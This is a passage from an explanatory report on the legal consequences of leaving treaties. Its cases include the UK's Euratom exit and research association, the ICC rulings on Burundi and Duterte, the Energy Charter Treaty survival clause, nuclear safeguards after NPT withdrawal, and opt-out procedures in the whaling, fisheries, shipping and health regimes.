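| ONR completes a three-month trial of the new system | March 2019 | 24 |

Japan was the simplest case because it already had a 1998 agreement with Britain. The two governments only had to confirm how that agreement would work without Euratom.

The UK Government (2018) forecast that a safeguards system as good as Euratom's would cost £12.7 million to set up and £9.1 million a year to run, at 2017 prices. These figures exclude the cost of negotiating the international agreements.

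Canada's approval came 30 days before the original exit day, 29 March 2019. In December 2017 a House of Commons committee had warned that leaving with no deal and no transitional arrangements would be "highly risky" for the nuclear industry, because Britain would be unable to guarantee its access to nuclear materials (Wired-Gov).

With a notice period of twelve months, one of the two usual lengths, Britain would have left on 29 March 2018. It then had neither the safeguards law nor the American agreement. Officials might have worked faster with less time, and the government could have started preparing before it gave notice. But it could not control some steps, such as the Canadian Parliament's timetable. Britain's partners also wanted nuclear trade to continue. If one of them had used the deadline to demand concessions, even two years might have been too short.

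Unlike in the earlier missile example, the notice period was needed mainly by the departing state, the United Kingdom. The time it needed depended on the replacements it had to build, but Article 50 allows two years whether a member is leaving a nuclear inspectorate or a customs union.

### What the extra time bought

Britain and the other EU members extended the Article 50 period three times, and Britain left both organisations on 31 January 2020. Under the withdrawal agreement, Euratom's rules continued to apply in Britain during a transition period that ended on 31 December 2020. Britain therefore had 45 months between giving notice and needing its own system, almost twice the original period.

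The ONR used the time to improve its system. In a later *Report to Parliament on the Government's Progress on the UK's Exit* (November 2019), the department said that the regulator had begun building a regime as effective and comprehensive as Euratom's, due to be completed by the end of 2020. Two years had been enough to build a system that met the IAEA's requirements, but the government had planned for a higher standard.

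The extensions also gave Britain time to publish guidance for nuclear companies and to negotiate a permanent amendment to its agreement with Japan. At the end of the transition, ownership of the fissile material in Britain passed from Euratom to the companies and public bodies entitled to use it.

Britain still needed a long-term arrangement with Euratom itself, which the two sides agreed in December 2020, days before the transition ended. It covers trade in nuclear materials and technology, research, and information exchange, and is separate from the wider trade agreement (UK Government's *UK-Euratom Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*).

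In June 2026, more than nine years after the UK gave notice, Parliament was still debating regulations to remove transitional rules left over from the Euratom exit and to replace Euratom-style questionnaires with the IAEA's own (Westminster Brief's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026)).

### Research after the exit

Britain could create its own inspectorate, but it could rejoin European research programmes only on terms that the EU accepted. Two days before the original exit date, Britain signed a contract with the European Commission that kept JET running until the end of 2020, whatever happened in the negotiations. The site had more than 500 skilled jobs.

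The trade agreement of December 2020 envisaged Britain becoming an associate of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme for 2021 to 2027, and of Euratom's separate research programme. An associated country pays into a programme and its researchers can compete for grants, but it is not a member of the EU or Euratom. Britain would also join Fusion for Energy, the EU agency that manages Europe's contribution to ITER. Fusion for Energy expected this to happen within about six months, and explained that Britain had no other way to continue in ITER.

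The association did not go ahead as planned. Physics World's *Delight as UK strikes deal to join the EU's flagship Horizon Europe* reports that it became a bargaining chip in the dispute over trade rules for Northern Ireland. The Windsor Framework settled that dispute in March 2023, but the two sides then argued about how much Britain should pay, since it had already missed more than two years of a seven-year programme.

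Britain and the EU reached a deal on 7 September 2023. Britain joined Horizon Europe and Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, from 1 January 2024. It paid nothing for 2021 to 2023, when its researchers were outside Horizon Europe (Reuters). EUbusiness puts the expected contribution to both programmes at almost €2.6 billion a year on average. The agreement kept a correction mechanism under which Britain pays more if its researchers win much more than it contributes.

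Britain decided not to join Euratom's research programme, so it stayed out of Fusion for Energy and ITER. A minister referred to the "lasting impact" of two years in which British researchers could not take part and British companies could not compete for ITER contracts (Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero*). The government instead planned to spend up to £650 million on domestic fusion until 2027, including facilities for handling fusion fuel and a training programme (UKRO's *UK Government Announces Domestic Alternative to Euratom*).

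Delay did more damage to research than to nuclear trade. A cooperation agreement signed a year late still allows trade in every later year, but a country that joins a seven-year research programme a year late loses that year, because the programme's end date does not change. During the delay, ITER also placed contracts with companies in other countries.

Britain might have sought a more limited role in ITER, such as associate membership. But ITER's members, including Russia, would have had to agree, the news service Science|Business reported in *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation*.

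### The effect on British participation

The best official account of British participation in Horizon Europe is in the European Commission's *Specialised Committee on Participation in Union Programmes* (2025), the minutes of a joint UK–EU committee meeting in December 2025. After almost two years of association, Britain's overall participation was similar to its level in the last years of the previous programme, Horizon 2020, but still below its average for 2014 to 2020.

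The results varied by type of grant. In 2024 Britain ranked first for participation in the Marie Skłodowska-Curie scheme, which supports researchers' training and mobility, and second in grants from the European Research Council, which funds research that scientists propose themselves. It did less well in projects that bring together organisations from several countries and in support for innovative companies. British officials partly blamed the political uncertainty of 2021 to 2023. A scientist can apply for an individual grant as soon as the rules allow, but a consortium takes longer to rebuild after its members have found other partners.

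The comparison also suggests that some of the decline came while Britain was still a full participant, if participation in the last years of Horizon 2020 was below the average for the whole programme. Researchers planning a five-year project will consider what happens after the notice period ends, but the minutes do not separate this effect from other causes. The minutes also count participations, not the money Britain lost.

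### The talks of 2025 and 2026

Relations improved after the first UK–EU summit in May 2025. That December, the two sides finished negotiating Britain's association to the Erasmus+ student exchange programme for 2027 (UK Government's *UK-EU* (2025)). In May 2026, they agreed to open talks on the European Innovation Council Fund, which invests in young technology companies (UK Government's *Joint statement following a meeting between the President of the European Commission* (2026)). Exclusion from this fund may be one reason British companies have had weak results in Horizon Europe.

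The main agreements at the second summit, on 20 November 2026, concerned food standards, carbon markets and a scheme for young people to live and work abroad, according to Edwicker's *FAQ* (2026). Britain has also looked beyond Europe on fusion, and in September 2026 it announced agreements with the United States on research and regulation (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026)).

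Britain could still return to ITER. At an event celebrating JET, the EU's head of Euratom research said that the EU wanted Britain back in its fusion programmes from 2028. Andrew Bowie, then the British minister for nuclear energy, defended staying out on the grounds that it had freed £650 million for other fusion research (New Scientist's *UK spurns European invitation to join ITER nuclear fusion project*). Switzerland, which is also outside the EU, rejoined Fusion for Energy in 2026, so its researchers and companies can contribute to ITER again (ITER).

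Horizon Europe ends in 2027, and its successor will run from 2028 to 2034. At the December 2025 meeting, British officials warned that another gap between programmes would be harmful. The Commission was open to informal discussions but said that formal negotiations could begin only after the EU had adopted the law creating the new programme.

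## Obligations that continue after a state has left

Britain and the EU negotiated for years over what would replace Britain's membership of Euratom. When a state leaves a treaty without a negotiated settlement, Article 70 of the Vienna Convention determines which obligations it still has, unless the treaty has its own rule.

### The default rule

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has left a treaty no longer has to perform it, but keeps the rights and liabilities that arose while it was a party. Suppose a fisheries treaty charges each member 5 million euros a year and sets catch quotas. One member exceeds its quota in 2030, fails to pay its dues for 2031, and leaves on 1 January 2032. It still owes the 5 million and remains responsible for the excess catch, but it owes no dues for 2032 or later years and is no longer bound by a quota.

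Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, leaving a treaty does not release a state from duties that bind it for other reasons. A state that left the Genocide Convention would still have to refrain from genocide, because customary law forbids it to every state. But other states might have no court in which to enforce that duty, because the convention lets one party sue another at the International Court of Justice and customary law gives no such right.

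A state can still be sued during its notice period, and the case can continue after it has left the treaty. In November 2012 the International Court of Justice drew a sea border between Nicaragua and Colombia under which Colombia lost a large area of water. Eight days later Colombia gave one year's notice that it was leaving the Pact of Bogotá, the 1948 treaty under which it had accepted the court's jurisdiction. Nicaragua filed a new case on 26 November 2013, the day before the exit took effect. The court ruled in 2016 that it could hear the case because Colombia was still bound when Nicaragua filed, and in 2022 it found that Colombia had violated Nicaragua's rights at sea.

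Negotiators can replace the default rule in Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Helfer gives the example of the 1982 law of the sea convention, under which a departing state keeps the financial and contractual obligations it acquired as a party, though this mostly repeats Article 70. The survival clauses in investment treaties go much further, because they also cover what a government does after it has left.

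### Crimes committed before the exit

Under Article 127 of the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a state that leaves the court must still pay what it already owes and cooperate with investigations and proceedings that began before its exit. Its exit also may not "prejudice in any way the continued consideration of any matter" that the court was already considering.

Burundi and the Philippines both gave notice after the prosecutor opened a preliminary examination, a first review of whether there are grounds to ask the judges to authorize a full investigation.

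| | Burundi | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary examination opened | 25 April 2016 | 8 February 2018 |
| Notice of withdrawal | 27 October 2016 | 17 March 2018 |
| Exit took effect | 27 October 2017 | 17 March 2019 |
| Judges authorised an investigation | 25 October 2017 | 15 September 2021 |

The judges authorised the Burundi investigation two days before Burundi left, so Article 127 clearly covered it. The Philippine investigation began two and a half years after that country left. It concerned killings in the "war on drugs" under Rodrigo Duterte, who was president at the time of the exit. The Philippines arrested Duterte on 12 March 2025 and handed him over to the court, where his lawyers argued that it had lost the power to try him.

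The pre-trial judges rejected this argument in October 2025, and the appeal judges upheld their decision on 22 April 2026. In the International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026), the five appeal judges agreed that the court can normally act only while the state concerned is a party, because otherwise it could go on exercising jurisdiction indefinitely and the right to leave would mean little. But Article 127 lets the court continue with any matter it was considering before the state left.

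The second step was to decide whether a preliminary examination is such a "matter". The defence pointed out that the French text uses the narrower word *affaires*. The majority answered that all language versions have equal authority, and that the broader reading better serves the statute's purpose of ending impunity. They also thought a state should not be able to escape by giving notice as soon as it learns that the prosecutor is looking into crimes on its territory. Judge Gocha Lordkipanidze dissented on this step.

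*A Not So Clean Break* (Opinio Juris, 2026) points out that the Duterte judgment also explained how Article 127 fits with the court's ordinary rules on jurisdiction, a question the Burundi ruling had left open. The answer partly favours departing states. The judges in the Burundi case had written that the court's power over crimes committed during membership had no time limit, but under the Duterte judgment the prosecutor apparently cannot begin examining such crimes after the state has left.

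A government that fears prosecution therefore has a reason to leave before the prosecutor opens a preliminary examination. The notice period limits this advantage because the prosecutor can still open one before the exit takes effect, without the judges' permission. The wording of Article 127 suggests that this is enough for the court to continue with the matter afterwards.

Duterte's lawyer, Nicholas Kaufman, told GMA News that an investigation could now open "even twenty years down the line". This objection has some force, because the judgment does not limit how long a preliminary examination may last. But the delay cannot add new crimes to the case. The warrant against Duterte covers 1 November 2011 to 16 March 2019, the exact period when the Philippines was a party.

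It is less clear that the Philippines had a duty to hand Duterte over, because the duty to cooperate covers only investigations that began before the exit. Lawyers for the victims argued that the surrender showed the government still considered itself bound. The defence replied that President Ferdinand Marcos Jr had often contested the court's jurisdiction. Politics probably explains the arrest better than Article 127, since the Marcos and Duterte families had been allies in the 2022 election but had since fallen out. Burundi had a clearer duty to cooperate, but its government refused.

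### Russia and the European Court of Human Rights

The Council of Europe expelled Russia on 16 March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights six months later, on 16 September. Under Article 58 of the convention, a state remains answerable for anything it did before it ceased to be a party. Victims of a Russian missile strike on 15 September could therefore take Russia to the European Court of Human Rights, but victims of a strike on 17 September could not, although the laws of war applied on both days.

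More than 17,000 applications against Russia were pending at the European Court of Human Rights when Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights. The court continued to decide them without Russia's participation. In July 2025 it held Russia responsible for widespread violations in Ukraine and for the 2014 missile strike that destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17.

In June 2022 Russia passed a law saying it would not carry out judgments that became final after 15 March of that year. The Council of Europe can no longer threaten to suspend or expel Russia. For now, applicants get an official finding and an award of money against Russia, which they might collect if a later Russian government wanted to rejoin the Council.

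### Twenty more years under the Energy Charter Treaty

The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 protects foreign investments in energy, from coal mines to solar farms. An investor who believes a government has treated it unfairly can take the dispute to independent arbitrators instead of the national courts. A party can leave on one year's notice, but the treaty continues for another 20 years to protect investments that existed on the day of exit.

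Article 70 would not give investors this protection. The International Law Commission explained in 1966 that the article preserves the rights of the states that were parties, and that the Commission had not tried to settle what happens to individuals' interests. Article 70 also concerns what happened before the exit, whereas the survival clause applies to new measures.

Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty on 1 January 2016, but the treaty's survival clause protects investments made before the exit until 2036. Rockhopper, a British oil company, had bought a stake in an offshore field in the Adriatic in 2014. Italy's parliament banned drilling close to the coast in December 2015, and the government refused the company a production permit on 29 January 2016. Rockhopper could still bring a claim under the survival clause, and in 2022 a tribunal awarded it about 190 million euros plus interest.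 An annulment committee cancelled the award in June 2025 because one of the arbitrators had not disclosed earlier criminal proceedings against him, but this didn't affect the survival clause. Several owners of solar plants also sued Italy over cuts to subsidies, some of them after it had left.

Similar clauses are common in treaties between two countries. Helfer cites periods of 10, 15 and 20 years. Huikuri and Shim count 176 cases between 1995 and 2021 in which one government ended a bilateral investment treaty on its own, 75 of them by India. A government that does this may still face claims for many years, but it gains some freedom at once because new investments are not protected.

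A survival clause can give a government a reason to leave sooner. The 20-year period starts on the day of exit, so if a government expects to leave eventually, each year it waits extends its obligations by a year.

### The EU's attempt to switch off the clause

Many European governments came to see the Energy Charter Treaty as an obstacle to climate policy, because it protects investments in fossil fuels. France, Germany and Poland left in December 2023, after EU members had failed to agree on a modernised text. The EU itself left on 28 June 2025, so claims against it are possible until June 2045.

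The EU also objected to some of these claims on legal grounds. In the Komstroy case of 2021, its Court of Justice ruled that an investor from one member state could not use the treaty's arbitration clause against another member state, because arbitrators would then decide questions of EU law outside the EU's courts. Tribunals mostly ignored such objections. In June 2024, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Energy Charter Treaty*, the EU and 26 member states, all except Hungary, signed a declaration on the subject and initialled an agreement with the same text.

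The signatories state that the arbitration clause never applied between EU members, so the survival clause cannot extend it. Under the text the European Union negotiated with its members, investors can still go to national courts. Euratom was meant to be a party too, but the Council of the European Union recorded that this required unanimity and that one delegation objected.

A tribunal might not follow the agreement for several reasons, the first of which concerns interpretation. Under the Vienna Convention, the parties to a treaty can settle its meaning through a later agreement, but normally all of them must agree. Japan, Switzerland and Turkey are parties to the Energy Charter Treaty but did not sign. *The Komstroy Declarations and the Inter Se Treaty on intra-EU Investment Arbitration* concludes that the declaration cannot count as an authoritative interpretation, and that it is uncertain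 whether either text will have the intended effect.

The EU members could instead defend their agreement as a change to the treaty among themselves. *Neutralising the ECT Sunset Clause Inter Se* (Braoudakis, Craveia and Baldon, 2024) examines whether such agreements can lawfully neutralise the survival clause. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention permits some of the parties to change a treaty among themselves if the treaty does not prohibit the change, and if the change does not affect the other parties' rights or defeat the treaty's purpose. Colli Vignarelli examines each condition and finds the European Commission's approach unconvincing because it does not clearly distinguish interpreting the treaty from changing it.

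Suppose France and Spain agree that their companies may no longer sue each other's governments under the Energy Charter Treaty. Japan's rights seem unaffected, since Japanese companies can still sue both governments. But under Article 16 of the treaty, a separate agreement between some parties cannot take away protection that is more favourable to investors. A tribunal could decide that this rules out the change.

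When an investor files a claim, it accepts the state's standing offer to arbitrate, which creates an agreement between the two. Tribunals generally hold that the state cannot cancel this agreement by making a deal with another state. An investor that has not yet filed has a weaker argument, though it could say, for example, that it built a power station because the treaty promised 20 years of protection.

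Finally, the arbitrators may not be subject to EU law. In 2022 a tribunal accepted the EU's objection in a case against Spain, but it applied EU law because its legal seat was in Stockholm. Tribunals seated outside the EU have generally rejected the objection. The Council of the European Union said it wanted an agreement partly because awards were circulating in countries outside the EU. Investors with unpaid awards against Spain have gone to courts in Australia and Britain, which rejected Spain's claim of immunity.

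The agreement is therefore likely to work best inside the EU, where national courts can refuse to enforce an award. It does not affect claims by investors from outside the EU. A British company such as Rockhopper is no longer an EU investor, so it could still rely on the survival clause against Italy. IISD's *Model Inter Se Agreement to Neutralize the Survival Clause* (2024) offers a way to include countries outside the EU, even those that have already left the treaty, but each would have to agree to give up the treaty's protection for its own companies.

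Survival clauses are easier to avoid in treaties between two states, because the two can delete the clause before they end the treaty. In 2020, 23 EU members did this for more than 100 treaties among themselves.

### Nuclear inspections after withdrawal

The standard IAEA inspection agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) remains in force only while the state is a party to the treaty. A state that leaves therefore also ends the inspectors' general right to check all its nuclear material.

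Other safeguards apply only to particular items. A country that sells a reactor, for example, can require the buyer to keep it under inspection for as long as the buyer has it. If a state bought one reactor on those terms and built two enrichment plants of its own, the requirement would cover only the reactor.

| What the state has | While it is an NPT party | After it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Imported reactor | inspected | still inspected, with the plutonium it produces |
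| Home-built plant that enriches imported uranium | inspected | safeguards continue on the imported uranium and what the plant makes from it |
| Home-built plant that enriches domestic uranium | inspected | not inspected |

The last plant would worry other countries most. Safeguards on supplied items cover whatever a state has made with foreign help, but a state that wants a bomb can try to build a separate programme without that help.

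An inspection agreement that a state made before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) can also remain in force after the state withdraws. North Korea accepted inspections of a Soviet-supplied research reactor in 1977, eight years before it joined the treaty. In principle that agreement did not depend on North Korea's membership, but no inspector has worked in the country since 2009.

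### The right to take equipment back

American law sets the minimum terms for U.S. nuclear cooperation agreements. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the other country must guarantee safeguards on everything it receives "so long as the material or equipment remains under the jurisdiction or control" of that country, even if the agreement ends. The safeguards must also cover plutonium or enriched uranium that the country produces with the supplied items.

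The United States must also have the right to require the return of material and equipment if a country without recognised nuclear weapons explodes a nuclear device, or if it "terminates or abrogates" its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Withdrawal from the NPT is not listed as a ground for return, but it would usually end the safeguards agreement, which should be enough to give the United States that right. However, a government might argue that it has not terminated an agreement that lapses by itself.

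Individual agreements can add to these terms. The Arms Control Association (2009) reports that the agreement with the United Arab Emirates also lets the United States demand everything back if the country starts enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. No other American agreement had such a condition at the time. The 2007 agreement with India makes it more expensive to demand an item back, because the country that does so must pay the item's fair market value and the costs of removing it.

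The United States and Saudi Arabia signed an agreement in July 2026, and the administration sent it to Congress the following month. The agreement could lead to an American-built enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia. A separate safeguards agreement would give inspectors additional access at sites where the two countries cooperate. The Arms Control Association (2026) objects that this access would not cover all the places where Saudi Arabia might work alone. It also warns that Saudi Arabia could try to seize the plant if relations broke down.

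UN Security Council Resolution 1887, reproduced in the United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts* (2009), "encourages" exporters to demand a right to take back supplied items if a buyer ends its safeguards agreement, withdraws from it or, in the view of the IAEA's board, fails to comply with it. It also "urges" them to require that safeguards on those items continue if the buyer ends the agreement.

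The trigger for return is broader than the American one, since it includes a finding of non-compliance. But these verbs do not create binding duties, and the resolution is addressed to exporters. If a country bought a reactor in 1985 under a contract with no return clause, the resolution gives the seller no right to demand its return.

### When a state refuses

An exporter's right to have nuclear equipment and material returned is hard to enforce. The exporter cannot lawfully use military force to recover a reactor, and a reactor that has run for years is too large and radioactive to ship back. Fresh fuel is easier to return if the withdrawing state cooperates, but the state keeps the knowledge its engineers have gained.

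India's first nuclear test shows how little a supplier may be able to do once it has delivered nuclear equipment. Canada had supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 test, which it called a peaceful explosion. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but the reactor stayed there and ran until 2010.

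Suppliers have more influence if a country still needs something from them. A power station that depends on imported fuel and spare parts may have to shut down when deliveries stop. That risk matters to a government that wants electricity, but less to one that has decided to build a bomb and accepts the consequences.

Even binding orders from the Security Council may not bring a state back into a treaty. After North Korea's second nuclear test in 2009, the Council repeated in Resolution 1874 its demand that the country return to the NPT and to IAEA safeguards. North Korea has done neither, despite years of sanctions.

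Debts are somewhat easier to enforce, because many states own property abroad. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty and applied it provisionally until 2009, but never ratified it. In 2014 a tribunal ordered Russia to pay about 50 billion dollars to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, and Dutch courts eventually upheld the award. Russia has not paid voluntarily, so the shareholders have pursued its property in several countries. This is slow and costly because embassies and other state property generally have immunity.

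### What makes an obligation survivable

An obligation is most likely to survive a state's withdrawal if it concerns something identifiable, if an institution can still rule on it or inspect it, and if the state has something to lose by refusing to comply.

| Obligation | Identifiable object | Forum after exit | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability for killings in the Philippines | crimes up to 16 March 2019 | the ICC | a government willing to make an arrest |
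| Russia's human rights liabilities | violations up to 16 September 2022 | the European Court of Human Rights | little at present |
| Protection of energy investments | investments that existed on exit day | arbitral tribunals | state property abroad |
| Safeguards on supplied nuclear items | listed equipment and material made with it | the IAEA | fuel, spare parts and future trade |

In each of these cases, someone could list what the obligation covers on the day the state leaves. A promise not to use knowledge gained as a member is much harder to preserve. If ten engineers spend five years in a joint enrichment programme and then go home, nobody can separate what they learned there from what they already knew or worked out later.

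After a state leaves a treaty, its remaining obligations can be enforced only by a body whose authority does not depend on the state's membership. The European Court of Human Rights could continue to hear cases against Russia after it left, even without a Russian judge. The IAEA's general right to inspect a state depends on the state's membership of the NPT and ends when the state withdraws. A former ITER member's share of decommissioning costs can be identified, but no court can order it to pay unless it accepts arbitration.

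Leverage is usually the weakest of the three. A supplier has most of it before delivery, when the buyer still wants the reactor and may accept permanent inspections to get it. Once the reactor is running, the supplier can only threaten to withhold what it has yet to provide. A supplier that wants safeguards to outlast the buyer's treaty membership therefore has to write them into the original sale.

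## Objecting to a rule instead of leaving the treaty

A state that leaves a treaty because of one rule also loses the other benefits of membership, and it may face debts and lawsuits for years. Some treaties instead let members opt out of individual rules through an objection procedure. Members adopt new rules by majority vote, and each rule binds every member except those that object within a fixed time. An ordinary treaty amendment, by contrast, usually binds only the states that ratify it. Like a right to withdraw, an opt-out protects a state that is outvoted, but the state can use it without giving up its membership.

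### The whaling procedure, step by step

The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) has a main text and a Schedule, which sets hunting seasons, protected species and catch limits. Each member government has one vote in the International Whaling Commission, which can amend the Schedule if three-quarters of those voting agree. An amendment then goes through these steps:

1. The commission notifies every member, which starts a 90-day period for objections.
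2. If nobody objects, the amendment binds all members when the 90 days end.
3. If any member objects, nobody is bound for another 90 days, and the others may object in that time as well.
4. If an objection arrives during the second period, the remaining members have at least 30 days from that date to object too.
5. The amendment then binds every member that has not objected. An objector stays exempt until it withdraws its objection.

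Suppose the commission notifies its members of a lower catch limit on 1 March 2030. State A objects on 20 May, ten days before the first period ends, so the second period runs until 28 August. State B objects on 20 August, which gives the other members until 19 September. If no one else objects, the limit then takes effect for everyone except A and B. Objections after 28 August do not extend the deadline again, so the process takes at most 210 days.

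The extra time is useful because whaling fleets compete for the same whales. A government might accept a lower limit if its rivals did, but not if their ships could take the whales its own left behind. For example, according to a 1964 circular reprinted by the Marine Mammal Commission, an American agency, Norway objected to an amendment almost twelve weeks after the whaling commission told members of Japan's objection, and the amendment stayed on hold for another 30 days.

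The convention's exit clause works in a similar way. A member can leave only on 30 June, and must give notice by 1 January of the same year. Any other member can then leave on the same day if it gives notice within a month of receiving a copy of the first notice. Norway and the Netherlands gave notice in the last days of 1958, and Japan followed on 6 February 1959, after the ordinary deadline. Japan cancelled its notice the day before it would have taken effect.

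### Norway, Japan and Iceland

In 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all catch limits for commercial whaling at zero from 1986. The moratorium would have failed if two of the 25 had voted against it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in time, but Peru withdrew its objection in 1983.

Norway still hunts minke whales under its objection. An objection frees a state only from the amendment it objects to, so Norway needed a second one. The International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018) separately bans commercial whaling of any population that the commission classes as a "Protection Stock". Norway objected in 1985 to that classification for the minke whales of the north-east Atlantic, according to the commission's *Annual Report 1998*.

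Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and sets its own quota. The other members of the International Whaling Commission could only ask it to stop. In *Resolution 1998-1* (1998), they noted with concern that Norway had raised its quota again despite three earlier resolutions. Such resolutions are recommendations, so Norway broke no legal duty by ignoring them. Norwegian whalers killed more than 11,800 minke whales after 1993, according to the Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group.

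Japan gave up its objection in the late 1980s. Statista's *Whaling no end in sight* reports that the United States had threatened to end Japan's access to American fishing grounds. The convention has no procedure for reviving an objection, so Japan used another provision that lets a government license whaling for scientific research. Its ships killed 17,637 whales under such permits between 1987 and 2019. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not meet the convention's test for research.

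In September 2018 the International Whaling Commission voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. On 26 December the Japanese government said it would resume commercial whaling, in a statement reproduced in the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Whaling Affairs*. Japan gave notice just before the 1 January deadline and left on 30 June 2019.

Since then Japan has hunted whales only in its own waters. It still cooperates with the commission and uses the commission's method to calculate some of its catch limits. The other members lost what control they had over whaling near Japan, but Japan ended the Antarctic hunt that many of them had opposed for decades.

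Iceland was a member in 1982 but did not object to the moratorium, so the moratorium bound it. It left in June 1992 and, as Helfer recounts, set up a rival body for the North Atlantic with other pro-whaling states. A member can't object after the deadline, but a state joining a treaty can try to attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes a provision for that state. In June 2001 Iceland applied to rejoin with a reservation to the moratorium.

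The depositary's *Status of International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* records that the commission refused to accept the reservation by 19 votes to none, with 16 members declining to take part. Iceland applied again in May 2002 and again that October, when the commission accepted the reservation by a single vote. Iceland had promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006.

Nineteen governments formally objected to the reservation, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *International Convention for the regulation of whaling* reproduces their notes. Italy, Mexico and New Zealand refused to treat Iceland as a fellow party. Several others, including Germany and the United States, said the convention would still apply between them and Iceland. Sweden tried to go further by declaring that the convention applied without the reservation. Iceland replied that under the Vienna Convention,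 such an objection only stops the disputed provision from applying between the two states. Iceland wanted to avoid that provision, so most of the objections left it with the exemption it had sought.

Portugal pointed out that Iceland could have objected within the 90-day period in 1982. By leaving and rejoining, Iceland in effect obtained an opt-out twenty years late, after ten years outside the convention. It resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Helfer mentions Caribbean countries that similarly left a human rights treaty and tried to rejoin with a reservation about the death penalty. If many states did this, the deadline for objections would have very little effect.

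### Objections that a state must justify

Norway never had to defend its objections before an independent body, but members of the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO), which manages fishing on the high seas, do. A member has 60 days to object, and must argue either that the decision breaks the organisation's convention or the law of the sea, or that it unjustifiably discriminates against that member. The member must also adopt an alternative measure with an equivalent effect. A panel, usually of three experts, then reviews the objection and the alternative.

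The first case concerned jack mackerel, a fish whose total stock had fallen by an estimated 65 per cent between 2006 and 2010. In early 2013 the members limited that year's catch to 360,000 tonnes and divided it according to what each had caught in 2010. Russia received nothing, although it had reported a catch of 41,315 tonnes, all of it by one ship, the *Lafayette*. French inspectors had found no fishing gear on board, and Peruvian records showed that four other vessels had transferred 31,275 tonnes to the ship. Russia objected and gave itself a limit of 19,944 tonnes, the share it would have had if the members had accepted its figures.

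The SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2013) concluded that giving Russia no share at all was unjustifiable discrimination, but that the decision was otherwise lawful. Russia had a long history in the fishery, and the other members would have gained its share as a windfall. The panel also rejected the limit of 19,944 tonnes that Russia had set itself, because those tonnes could have come out of what the other members were entitled to catch. It recommended that Russia fish only if the total catch seemed likely to stay below 360,000 tonnes, and stop when the total reached that figure.

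The panel took 45 days, and a month later Russia agreed to follow its recommendations, according to SPRFMO's *Russian Federation accepts Recommendations* (2013). Panel member Carvajal (2013) wrote in *Separate Opinion of Sra. Valeria Carvajal* that she would have preferred to recommend the same compromise without finding discrimination, but the rules did not allow it. The rules therefore give a panel that wants to offer a practical solution a reason to find fault.

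Ten years later, Russia objected again. The members had raised the total catch by 20 per cent but cut the percentage shares of Russia and most others to make room for Chile and three newcomers. Russia wanted the full 20 per cent increase, or about 35,450 tonnes. The SPRFMO Review Panel's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2023) found no proof that the new shares were discriminatory, but criticised the hurried process, in which the members had fixed the shares for ten years in principle after five days of talks. The panel recommended a limit for Russia of at most 33,974 tonnes, 15 per cent more than the year before.

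In both cases the total catch limit stayed in place. Under the whaling rules, Russia could have exempted itself. The panels instead treated each objection as a dispute over one member's share, and looked for a figure that would do little harm to the other members.

### Shipping, health and the ozone layer

SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, has an opt-out for amendments because ratification was too slow. Under its 1960 version, amendments needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 entered into force. The 1974 version introduced "tacit acceptance" for most technical rules, which means that parties accept an amendment unless they object within a set time, normally two years and never less than one. The amendment fails for everyone if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors together have at least half of the world's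 merchant shipping by tonnage. Otherwise, it takes effect for all parties except those that objected.

The whaling convention has no such threshold. If every whaling country had objected to the moratorium and kept its objection, the rule would still have taken effect, but only for countries that did not hunt whales commercially. The tonnage test prevents this in shipping, because a safety rule can't take effect if the countries where most ships are registered object to it.

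The International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's rules on the international spread of disease, also bind members that do not object. In June 2024 the World Health Assembly adopted amendments that created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". Most members had until 19 July 2025 to reject them. The United States rejected them on 18 July, saying they threatened national sovereignty. It was already leaving the WHO, but American officials said the amendments would have become binding despite the withdrawal if the country had not rejected them. The rejection did not cancel the earlier version of the regulations.

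A state can reject such amendments without giving acceptable reasons. If it accepts them with a reservation to one article, the other members can object, and if at least a third of them do, the Assembly may vote on the reservation. Rejecting all the amendments is therefore easier than rejecting a small part of them, which seems counterproductive if the aim is to keep states under as many of the same rules as possible.

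Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, parties cannot opt out of an "adjustment", a change to the timetable for a chemical that the treaty already covers. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The new timetable binds every party six months after the depositary circulates it. In 2007 the parties used this procedure to bring forward the phase-out of one group of chemicals, HCFCs, by ten years.

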